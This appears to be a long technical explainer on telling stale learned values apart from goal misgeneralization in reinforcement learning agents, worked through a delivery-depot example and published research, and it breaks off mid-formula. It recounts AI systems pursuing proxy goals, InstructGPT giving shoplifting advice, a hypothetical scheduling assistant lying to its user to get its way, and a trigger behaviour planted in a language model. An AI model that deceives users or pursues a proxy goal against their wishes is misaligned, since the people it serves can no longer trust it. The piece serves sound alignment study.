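# How to tell an outdated learned value from goal misgeneralization in an agent that pursues the wrong thing

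## How an agent comes to pursue something that no longer pays

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called a reward, after each action. Training then makes the actions that brought high rewards more frequent. An agent trained this way sometimes keeps pursuing something that no longer brings reward.

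An agent may pursue something that is no longer rewarded because its learned value is outdated. ItRightly learned what the thing was worth, but its estimate did not change when the worth did. The cause may instead be goal misgeneralization, in which training rewarded the right thing throughout, but the agent learned another goal that matched the right one in the situations it met. The two goals now lead to different actions. In either case, an observer sees an agent competently pursuing the wrong thing. New experience of the changed reward can correct an outdated value, whereas correcting a misgeneralized goal takes training situations in which the right goal and the learned one lead to different actions.

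### Reward, policy and value

Reward is the numerical score that follows an action, and training uses it to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Unlike a reward in the everyday sense, it need not be something the agent wants, and the agent may not receive it after training.

The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes, given what it observes. For a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per situation. In larger systems it is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it.

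Reward alone is a poor guide to single actions, because many useful actions pay nothing at the moment the agent takes them. A van earns nothing for leaving its garage. Many reinforcement learning methods therefore estimate values. The value of a state or an action is the total reward that the agent can expect from that point on, and a value estimate is its current guess at that total. (Designers often count distant rewards for less than near ones. The arithmetic below leaves that out.)

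*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, classes actor-critic methods as policy-based. In these methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a set of value estimates used to grade the actor during training. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic. The two can disagree, so the critic's estimates may not show what the agent is pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a video-game agent whose actor and critic had learned to favour different things.

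### One update, with numbers

A delivery agent makes the arithmetic concrete. Each site where it works has two depots. A parcel lies at depot A, and fetching it pays 10. A trip to depot B pays 4. The agent keeps one estimate per depot, Q(A) and Q(B), both 0 at the start. It usually drives to the depot with the higher estimate and now and then tries the other. After each trip it revises the estimate for the depot it visited:

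Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward from the trip just made, and α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one trip can move the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between that reward and the reward the agent expected.

With α = 0.2, the first trip to A moves Q(A) from 0 to 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. The second moves it to 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6, the third to 4.88, and after twenty trips it is about 9.9. Q(B) rises towards 4 in the same way. By now the agent drives to A nearly every time, which is the right choice because A gives the higher reward.

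Suppose that A stops giving a reward once Q(A) has reached 10. The same rule then lowers Q(A) to 8 after one unrewarded trip, and to 6.4, 5.12, 4.10 and 3.28 after the next four. After the fifth trip, Q(A) is lower than Q(B), so the agent switches to B.

In a problem this small, then, an agent that keeps learning from its own rewards soon corrects its mistake. If it persists, something has blocked the correction or slowed it down. Developers often block it by stopping training before they put an agent to work. The weights of such a frozen agent no longer change, so Q(A) can stay at 10 forever even if every trip to A brings a reward of zero. Correction can also be slow because of how the agent updates Q(A). With α = 0.05, it needs eighteen unrewarded trips before it gives up on A. An agent that sets Q(A) to the plain average of all its past rewards from A needs more than a hundred and fifty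 after a hundred rewarded trips.

### Storing a value and planning

An estimate such as Q(A) is a cached value, which the agent stores and acts on without working out the action's consequences again. A planning agent instead has a model of its environment (which road leads where, what lies at each depot, how much reward each thing gives) and chooses by working out what would follow from each option. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the two as opposite ends of a trade-off. Cached values take little computation to use but are inflexible, while planning adapts to changed circumstances but takes more time and memory and is prone to errors of calculation.

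Cached values can save a lot of computation. If a route passes ten junctions with three exits each, a planner that checks every route must compare 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. An agent with cached values compares three numbers at each junction, thirty in all. Real planners prune most of the routes, but pruning introduces errors of its own.

What the agent gives up is any connection between the number and the thing that earned it. Nothing in Q(A) = 10 refers to a parcel. Suppose a notice reaches the agent that parcels have stopped paying. A planner alters one entry in its model, recomputes, and drives to B on the next trip. A caching agent has no step at which the notice could enter its choice. As Daw and colleagues point out, its stored values stay put even when the change is known, until it takes the action again and meets the new outcome. (Planning is no guarantee either. A planner that has had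 no news of the change still has 10 in its model, and it drives to A too.)

Correction is slower on longer routes. Suppose the agent first turns north at a junction and then enters depot A, and stores a value of 10 for each step. Turning north earns no reward itself, so its estimate has to come from the estimate for entering A. The usual rule for this, Q-learning, replaces r in the update with r plus the best stored value at the next step. Let α = 0.2, and let the stored value of turning south to B be 4. On the first unrewarded trip, the agent turns north while the estimate for entering A is still 10, so the estimate for turning north doesn't change. On the second trip it falls to 9.6. The agent needs ten unrewarded trips before it stops turning north, compared with five when it stored a single number.

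Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations* that when one payoff changes, a model typically needs updating in one place, while cached values need updating at every step that leads to the payoff, which takes much more new learning.

Many systems combine planning with cached values. Game-playing programs, for example, commonly search a few moves ahead and then use a cached value in place of everything further off. An agent that plans carefully can therefore still rely on an outdated value.

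### The depot agent in two versions

Some months later, the delivery agent drives to A, as it always has, and gets a reward of 0. The reward at B is still 4. Either of the following could explain why the agent goes to A.

In version S (for stale), the parcel is still at A, but it no longer earns a payment anywhere. The agent's estimate of 10 was accurate when the agent learned it, but the agent has not updated it since the payments ended.

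In version M (for misgeneralization), the reward rule stays the same but the sites change. In training, the parcel was at depot A at every site, so "fetch the parcel" and "go to depot A" produced the same trips and the same rewards, and the reward favored neither goal. Fetching the parcel was the intended goal, the one the designers meant the agent to learn from the reward. Going to A was a proxy, something that accompanied the intended goal in training but can occur without it. The agent learned the proxy. Its owners then sent it to new sites where A is empty. These sites are outside its training distribution, the range of situations it met in training and how often it met each. The agent would still receive a reward of 10 for fetching a parcel at these sites if it found one.

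| | Version S | Version M |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel at depot A | Still there | Absent at the new sites |
| Payment for the parcel | Ended everywhere | Unchanged |
| What a trip to B pays | 4 | 4 |
| Recent entries in the log | Went to A, earned 0 | Went to A, earned 0 |
| Older entries in the log | Went to A, earned 10 | Went to A, earned 10 |

The record an operator is most likely to have is a log of routes and earnings, and in both versions it shows a long run of tens followed by a run of zeros. The log doesn't record whether a parcel was there or whether the payment rule had changed. More trips of the same kind don't help, since each adds a line that reads "A, 0" in both cases. An operator who reasons from the log alone will probably settle on whichever explanation comes to mind first.

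Each version has only one fault because someone designed it that way. But payment could end in the same month that the agent moves to new sites, and the agent would then have both faults.

### Where the two ideas come from

The idea that a stored value can outlast the reward it was learned from comes from research on animal habits. In 1985 the psychologist Anthony Dickinson described behavioural autonomy, in which an animal keeps making a learned response regardless of the outcome's current value. He attributed it less to the amount of practice than to a side effect of practice, which is that an overtrained animal no longer experiences its rewards varying with its performance. Brief training in which effort and reward were only weakly related also favoured autonomy, so the same activity could be a deliberate action or a habit, depending on how the animal had learned it. Daw and colleagues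 proposed a computational account of this, in which the brain has a caching system, linked to the dorsolateral striatum, and a planning system, linked to the prefrontal cortex, and relies on whichever is less uncertain about the value in question. Planning dominates early because it makes better use of limited experience. After long practice at a simple task, the caching system takes over because it retrieves stored values and so avoids the errors of a long calculation. Their simulations reproduced the pattern in devaluation experiments, where researchers make a food worthless after training and test whether rats still work for it. The two-way split is a simplification, and *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews several theories that combine planning with stored routines. It also describes rats that begin to hesitate again at a choice point after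 an unannounced change in which turn is rewarded, until they form a new routine. A frozen agent cannot relearn in this way, which limits the comparison with animals.

Goal misgeneralization comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem to at least 2016, often by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who care more about food and love. They then gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, they trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Version M of the depot example copies this design. They took the name for the failure from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), who stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization*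 that it can arise even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and repeatedly lost reward, although it could observe its past rewards. This looks very much like a habit that no longer earns reward, but the rule for earning reward had never changed. Work that draws on both traditions is recent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) took inspiration from psychological models of associative learning to predict which goals an agent will carry into unfamiliar settings.

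## The two explanations stated exactly

The two depot agents are easy to tell apart because each has one fault by design. An investigator studying a real agent doesn't start with that information, so each explanation needs conditions they can check separately.

### When a value is stale

An agent acts on a stale value when four things are true:

1. It chooses an action because of a stored estimate of the reward that follows.
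2. That estimate was once accurate for the situations in which the agent now uses it.
3. The payoff of the action in those same situations has since changed.
4. The agent has not revised the estimate since the change.

Let V₀ be the reward that the action actually led to when the agent learned its estimate Q, and let V be the reward it leads to now. If the learned value is outdated, Q ≈ V₀, V differs from V₀, and Q has not changed. For depot A in version S, Q and V₀ are both 10 and V is 0.

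An estimate is outdated only if it was once accurate. Suppose depot A gives an average reward of 2, but the agent tried it only on three lucky days when the reward was 10. The agent overestimates A, but the estimate isn't outdated because it was wrong from the start.

An action's payoff can change because the reward changes or because the action leads to a different outcome. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents in changing environments, attaches a time index to both the reward, Rₜ, and the rule for what follows each action, Pₜ. In version S the reward changed because payments ended. If roadworks had instead turned the northern road into a dead end, the stored value of turning north would be just as outdated, even though parcels still paid 10.

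An agent can also miss a change while it is still learning. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment in which the learner first travels whole routes. The experimenter then changes the later part of each route, and the learner practises only that part. Because the starting points never appear in this second phase, a learner that relies purely on cached values does not update its estimates for them, and it still prefers the start that used to lead to the better outcome.

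Some agents update one stored quantity but not another. An agent with a successor representation stores predictions of which states will follow the present one, and stores the rewards of those states separately. It adapts quickly when rewards change but slowly when the routes between states change. For such an agent, the investigator has to determine whether it failed to update the predictions or the rewards.

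### When a goal has misgeneralized

Goal misgeneralization has different conditions:

1. The training reward was correct throughout, meaning that it always scored the intended goal.
2. In training, pursuing a proxy earned the same reward as pursuing the intended goal, or nearly the same.
3. The agent now meets situations in which the two earn different rewards.
4. In those situations it competently pursues the proxy.

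Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the middle two conditions into mathematics. They write the true goal as a single reward function R, with no time index. Only the mix of levels (mazes, in their experiments) differs between training and deployment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

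argmax V(proxy) ⊆ argmax V(true goal)

Here V is a policy's expected total reward in that level, and argmax gives the policies with the highest V. In such a level, training never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. Distinguishing levels are discriminating situations, in which the choice of goal affects the reward.

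Training may leave the proxy in place even if some training situations distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose the parcel had been somewhere other than A at one training site in a hundred. An agent that always drove to A would have averaged 9.9 out of a possible 10. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and if it tolerates a shortfall of one per cent, it can stop with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, there is a policy that is near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy in deployment. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the learning algorithm.

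Shah and colleagues built an example of this in a small grid world, where an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shields had never earned reward in training, and the agent had eaten some apples, so it had the information it needed to learn that apples were rewarded and shields were not. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in the 25-step training episodes.

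Researchers define goal misgeneralization in two main ways. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earn little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour look goal-directed. To measure goal-directedness, they compare how probable the agent's path would be under two hypotheses: that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, or that it came from a "device", which merely maps each observation to an action. They tried this on rule-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that headed for the goal's old position after the goal had moved was rated goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route scored about 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals to consider.

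Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of tasks, so that the definition applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as doing the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

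The two definitions disagree about an agent that could not have achieved the intended goal anyway. Imagine that the parcels at the new sites lie behind a type of gate that the depot agent has never learned to open, and that it drives to A. It earns little and heads purposefully for the wrong place, which is enough for Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. Their version suits diagnosis better, since an agent that can't open the gate would fail whatever its goal was. It is also harder to apply, because testing a capability may mean tuning the model, and they offer no threshold for how quick the tuning must be. (They call their account of capability provisional.)

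Neither definition mentions time, so an investigator who scores Version S by today's reward could easily conclude, wrongly, that it has misgeneralized. Version S also earns little, drives competently to a definite place, and is capable of going to B. Langosco and colleagues exclude Version S only because they require the agent's observations to have changed, and Shah and colleagues exclude it only because they apply one scoring rule to both training and test.

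### Changed payoffs and changed inputs

Machine-learning researchers already had terms for the two kinds of change involved. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) defines real concept drift as a change in P(y|x), the right answer y for a given input x, while the mix of inputs, P(x), stays the same. A recommendation system faces this when a user's mood changes what they want to see. In virtual drift, P(x) changes while the right answer to each input stays the same.

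A stale value requires a change in the payoff for the same inputs, while goal misgeneralization requires a change in the inputs themselves. Neither change is enough by itself, because each failure also depends on what the agent has learned. An agent that revises its estimates promptly has no stale value even if payments change every month, and an agent that learned to look for parcels can move to new sites and still pursue the right goal.

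The two kinds of drift can occur together. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reserves the word "pure" for cases where only the inputs change, and keeps a broader definition for mixed cases. Results alone may not show which kind has occurred. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), which concerns software that estimates flow from other measurements, gives two examples that nobody could tell apart by their output alone. The run of zeros in the depot log doesn't show which kind occurred either.

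Two questions separate the kinds of change, and both cross old conditions with new ones:

- Would today's behaviour in today's situation have paid under the reward rule used in training?
- Does the same behaviour still pay in the training situations?

For version S, the first answer is yes and the second is no. A trip to A with a parcel waiting there would have earned 10 under the old rule, but it now earns nothing at any site. For version M, the first answer is no and the second is yes. A trip to an empty depot would have earned nothing even on the first day of training, while a trip to A still earns 10 at the original sites. These answers follow from the definitions, not from an experiment, and they have one exception. If the new rule removes the reward only at the new sites, both answers can be yes even though the agent earns nothing, and the rule change is then the cause.

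Sometimes nobody knows how a model's behaviour would have been rewarded in training. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. The raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and one of the model's developers guessed that they had disagreed about such answers. If they would have scored a refusal lower, the model did what it was rewarded for, and the fault lay in the reward.

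### Keys and Chests

In the game Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using up one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although they could use only half the keys. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

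Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. They also mixed some key-rich mazes into training. With standard training, agents kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich. In a simpler game, where a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, about 1% was enough.

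An outdated value seems a natural explanation. In training every key opened a chest, so an agent that valued each key at one chest was right. In the test mazes seven keys out of ten open nothing, so keys are worth less on average, and the agent may not have updated its value for them. The rival explanation is that the agent learned to gather keys, which was a good proxy for opening chests as long as keys were scarce.

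The facts favour misgeneralization. Opening a chest gives the same reward as it did in training, and a key still opens one chest. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the surplus keys would have been just as useless under the training reward. In the original mazes, collecting every key still helps the agent earn reward.

The phrase "the worth of a key" makes the other reading tempting because it groups together situations that differ. If the input is described as the whole maze, it is new, but if it is described only as "a key", it is the same as before and its average payoff has dropped from one chest to 0.3 of a chest. The description should match what the agent observes. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent received the maze as a 15-by-15 grid, so its input showed how many keys and chests there were. An agent that perceived only the key in front of it would be a much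 harder case, and its single stored number could fairly be called "stale".

The same game would give a clear case of staleness if the mazes still had 3 keys and 10 chests but chests no longer earned a reward. An agent that kept collecting keys there would be acting on an estimate that was right for those same mazes before the reward changed.

### The scheduler

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to arrange the social life of its user, Alice, who usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, and the assistant knows this but keeps proposing restaurants. When Alice asks for a video call, the assistant talks her out of it by falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. Shah and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization. The intended goal was to arrange meetings where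 Alice prefers, but the assistant learned to arrange them in restaurants.

According to the stale-value explanation, restaurant bookings used to please Alice but no longer do, and the assistant still values them as before. Its knowledge of her new wishes doesn't refute this, since an agent can know of a change and still act on a cached value. The lie suggests that the assistant is working out how to bring about a restaurant meeting, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a planner with an outdated value for such meetings might lie too.

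Alice opens with the same request before and during the pandemic, asking the assistant to set up a meeting with her friend Bob, and it offers the same restaurant both times. If nothing else in its input has changed, the same offer to the same request used to earn approval and now earns a refusal, which fits a stale value. Alice then asks for a video call, which changes the input. Booking a restaurant after such a request would presumably have scored badly in training too, if Alice had ever made one. The assistant still pursues a restaurant when the intended goal calls for something else, which fits misgeneralization.

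Several facts would therefore decide a real case:

- what the developers rewarded, whether restaurant bookings as such or Alice's satisfaction with the meeting
- whether Alice ever wanted something other than a restaurant during training, and how the assistant's choices then scored
- what the assistant could observe about the pandemic and about her wishes when it made each offer.

Saying that the payoff changed assumes that Alice's later wishes are the ones that count, and that assumption isn't a fact about the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes another Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her fast food. An assistant that keeps refusing looks outdated, but it is doing exactly what she first asked. Carroll and colleagues model a person's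 changing preferences as a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind, and point out that adding the state of mind to the agent's input doesn't settle which of those functions we should use to judge its actions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related distinction between people who learn more about what they wanted all along and people whose values change. If Alice, in the scheduler example, always wanted to see her friends without falling ill, the pandemic changed only the best way to do that, not the intended goal. If she has permanently lost her taste for restaurants, we can call the assistant's old estimate outdated only after deciding that it should follow her new taste. That decision is easy in her case but not in the fast-food case.

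### Is the difference one of kind?

Sceptics can argue that a change over time is just another unfamiliar situation. If the date counts as an input, a parcel in June is a different input from a parcel in March, and training covered only dates on which parcels earned reward. The goals "fetch parcels" and "fetch parcels while they earn reward" agreed throughout training and diverged afterwards, which is the pattern of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues warn that a learned goal may depend on features that stayed fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. A stable reward rule is also such a feature, so their warning gives the argument some support.

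The argument works in principle. Lesort and colleagues similarly attribute every drift to a hidden context variable, although they insist on distinguishing the types of drift because each affects learning differently. But the two cases differ in what the agent can observe. If nothing the agent observes differs between March and June, no fixed rule for turning observations into actions is right in both months, because the rule sends the van to A in both or in neither. For the agent that moved to new sites, the rule of going where the parcel is works everywhere. Its designers could have taught it that rule by varying the parcel's position, but the first agent could not have been shown June's payments in March.

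So the two explanations differ in kind once the investigator has fixed what the agent observes, but changing what it observes can change which one applies. Suppose a notice at the gate announces the end of payments. A rule that takes account of notices would now be right in both months, so an agent that ignores the notice because no notice mattered in training has misgeneralized.

Another objection is that in an agent that does no planning, a misgeneralized goal may be just a wrong number. Version M has an estimate of 10 for a depot at a new site that gives a reward of 0. Version S has the same estimate for a depot that also gives 0, so it seems odd to call these two different kinds of error.

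The two versions differ in prediction error when they return to a training site. Version S expects 10 there and gets 0, so its error is −10, and if it is learning, each visit lowers its estimate. Version M expects 10 and gets 10, so further practice at such sites leaves it no error to learn from.

A goal can also misgeneralize without any cached value. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that infers a user's preferences from two of her past choices and then searches for the flight that suits them best. She likes cheap daytime flights and, above all, non-stop ones. Both times, she had chosen a non-stop night flight although a cheaper flight was available. A taste for expensive night flights explains these choices as well as her real preferences do. The assistant happens to infer that taste and books the flight she would like least. According to *The Alignment Problem from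 a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a planner with a biased reward model can get worse as its model of the environment improves, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Even in agents that store values, those values may not match the behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues found with the actor and critic in CoinRun.

A frozen agent's learned value can be stale even though the agent never updates. A stored estimate is stale if it once matched the payoff but no longer does, whether or not the agent is still learning. A printed timetable goes out of date in the same way. But because freezing prevents updates, the lack of one is not evidence of staleness. The investigator still has to show that the estimate was once right for the same situations and that the payoff then changed.

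An agent with fixed weights can still adapt through its context, the record of observations, actions and rewards that forms part of its input. Run and Ding survey agents that adapt only in this way. They count a piece of context as valid, however old it is, if using it leads to better decisions under present conditions than ignoring it. These agents can therefore hold stale context. When one fails after the reward changes, Run and Ding suggest that the evidence in its context may have been wrong, or that its training never included a case in which old context stopped being valid. The second explanation is close to goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned to rely on its history in training, where doing so was always right.

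Goal misgeneralization can happen while an agent is still learning. Shah and colleagues put a continually learning agent in a world where trees grew back faster when more were left standing, and rewarded it for chopping them under a rule that never changed. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it felled every tree in most copies of the world. New trees then appeared very slowly, so it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent had experienced up to a given moment as its training, and the next moment as the test.

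Finally, a frozen agent may pursue a reward that its owners have since replaced, even though its goal generalized correctly. Suppose a depot agent learned to fetch parcels wherever they lay and still does so at new sites, but its owners now pay only for empty crates. Carroll and colleagues give a more troubling example, a therapy chatbot trained on a model of what its user, Charlie, wanted at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that time, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general risk that alignment to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Agents like these seem to be chasing a proxy when scored by the new reward, but they are doing well in new situations by the reward that trained them. More varied training on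 that old reward would only make them better at pursuing an outdated goal.

### Four cases

The table applies the two crossed questions to an agent that keeps driving to depot A. The answers describe only the agent's environment. A stale value also requires that the agent's estimate was once accurate and has not been revised, and goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent competently pursue the proxy.

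| Case | Would going to A in today's situation have paid under the training reward? | Does going to A still pay in the training situations? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale value only | Yes | No | The parcel is still at A, but parcels no longer pay anywhere |
| Goal misgeneralization only | No | Yes | A is empty at the new sites, and parcels still pay |
| Both | No | No | A is empty at the new sites, and parcels no longer pay anywhere |
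| Neither | Yes | Yes | The reward has always paid for reaching A, with or without a parcel, although the designers wanted parcels, so the reward was wrong from the start |

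## What training records, behaviour and value readings can show

An investigator can gather a good deal of evidence before changing the agent or its surroundings. The developers may have training records, the operators have seen the agent's choices, and anyone with access to the network can read the values it computes. The records usually help most, because both explanations are partly about the past.

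### Checking for other faults

An agent may go to the wrong place because it has lost the skill to do better. To check for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents in mazes where the same moves serve both the proxy and the intended goal. An agent that does well there has kept its skills. They then scored the agents on how well they pursued the proxy, a measure never used in training. They could not easily define a proxy for Keys and Chests, so they counted the keys each agent carried. The test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The results suggested that agents that failed at the intended goal still had enough skill to pursue the proxy.

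The competence check should use a task that the suspected change did not affect. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) put agents in a grid world with two targets, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. They later cut the first reward to 1 and let the agents practise only near that target. A caching agent kept going to the first target from everywhere else and received 1. Two simple planning agents mostly moved back and forth and received nothing. They failed because they had updated only some of their estimates, but an observer could easily have concluded that they had lost their skills.

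The behaviour may also still earn high reward. If the designers wrote the wrong reward, an agent can score well on it while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the training reward. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two problems. The investigator can check by running the original reward code, with every term included, on recent episodes. Suppose the depot agent's reward also subtracts fuel, and the trip to B burns 5 more than the trip to A. Then B is worth 4 − 5 = −1 compared with 0 for A, so driving to A, the empty depot, is the right choice under this reward.

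Finally, the agent may have had little or no chance to learn of the change. Its developers may have frozen it, or its operators may never have given it the new information. Wan and colleagues also mention that some learning methods reduce the step size or the amount of exploration over time, on the assumption that the environment will stay the same. In any of these cases, the agent's persistence is no evidence about how it would respond to the new payoff.

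### Going through the record

How much an investigator can learn from training records depends on what the developers kept. In PPO, a common actor-critic method, each record contains the situation, the action, the reward, the probability that the policy gave to the action, the critic's value estimate, and an estimate of how much better than average the action was. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses records of this kind to trace behaviour back to training. An investigator can also use them to compare the critic's value estimate with the actual reward at any point in training.

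The depot log recorded only routes and earnings. A column for whether a parcel was at A would have distinguished the two versions, because the entry would be "parcel, 0" in version S and "no parcel, 0" in version M.

It also matters whether training records keep the model's original answers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied a language model whose training logs held only hashes, short codes computed from the text. The individual answers that had shaped the model were gone, so part of the analysis had to use new answers from a saved copy of the model.

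| Question for the record | Answer that favours a stale value | Answer that favours goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| When did the payoff stop? | On a certain date, including at places the agent already knew | When the agent reached new situations, while familiar places kept paying |
| Did any update follow? | None, or updates that drew mostly on old data | Updates at familiar places, where the estimate was still right |
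| How often did the agent revisit the thing? | Rarely or never while it was still learning | Often at familiar places, and the visits still paid |
| Did training contain discriminating situations? | Yes, and the agent chose the intended goal in them | None, or very few |

The date payments ended is the most useful single fact, but it can mislead if the agent moved to new sites that same month. The investigator should then look for later trips to the old sites. A single entry from one of those trips shows whether the payoff changed at that site, since it would read "parcel at A, 0" if it did and "parcel at A, 10" if it did not.

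**Updates and visits.** An agent that pursues A keeps visiting A, so if it is still learning, it collects the evidence that should correct it. With α = 0.2, forty unrewarded trips should lower Q(A) from 10 to about 0.001. If the log contains forty such trips with learning switched on, and the agent still drives to A, either the updates are not reaching the estimate or something other than the estimate is choosing the action. This also holds for version M, because an empty depot at a new site also produces a prediction error of −10.

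However, knowing that training continued is not enough. The investigator needs to know both when each update happened and what data it used, because many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training draws at random. Suppose the depot agent learns from its last 1,000 trips to A. After 100 unrewarded trips, nine-tenths of the buffer still consists of trips with a reward of 10, so the estimate settles near 9. It doesn't fall below B's reward of 4 until more than 600 trips have gone unrewarded. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) notes that incorrect, out-of-date data can stay in a buffer for a long time.

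**Discriminating situations.** If a training record has no discriminating situations, misgeneralization is possible but not proven, because the agent may have learned the right goal anyway. A few such situations don't rule it out either. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese placed somewhere in a region at the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region step by step, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Other proxies can be corrected with fewer discriminating situations. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly. An investigator therefore needs to check what the agent did in these situations as well as count them.

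The training record should also cover training before the current reward was introduced. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one object and then on another kept valuing features of the first. An investigator who sees only the second stage would find no evidence of where that preference came from.

### Tracing behaviour to particular records

Ideally, the investigator could identify the training episodes that taught the agent to go to A. Data attribution methods are meant to do this by calculating how much each record contributed to a behaviour. Hu and colleagues compare how training on a record changes the network's weights with the change that would make the chosen action more likely. If the two changes point in a similar direction, the record helped to form the behaviour. In several small environments, they found that the most harmful records had misleading advantage estimates,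 which marked poor actions as better than average or good ones as worse.

The attribution scores cover a single round of training, because an agent's early experience also affects what it experiences later. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution across several rounds. Tracing an outdated value would require this, since the agent may have learned it from episodes much earlier in training.

An experiment by Nautiyal gives reason for caution about such scores. He planted a behaviour in a small language model by rewarding it for answering one nonsense word with another, so he knew in advance which records were responsible. Several attribution methods found those records at more than four times the rate of chance. But a ranking by the size of each update, which used no information about the behaviour, did about as well and beat the best method in two of three training runs. The methods had mostly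 picked out the training steps that changed the model, and could not identify which answers within a step were responsible.

Retraining without the suspect records gave clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, leaving them out reduced the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out an equal number of other records made no difference.

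### Why choices at one time cannot decide

The depot example shows why an investigator cannot work out the explanation from the agent's choices when the training record is missing.

Consider two frozen agents. The caching agent has the outdated estimates Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 4. The other agent stores no estimates, and chooses whatever earns most under a reward of its own, R′, which gives 10 for reaching A and 4 for reaching B. Both go to A. They also agree if they sometimes try the lesser option. A common rule picks A with probability

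1 / (1 + e^(−(10 − 4)/T))

where T sets how often the agent deviates from its best option. With T = 3, both agents go to A on 88% of trips. More trips of the same kind only confirm the 88%.

The same construction works for longer routes. Take any frozen table of values Q and define a reward for each action by

R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − max Q(s′, a′)

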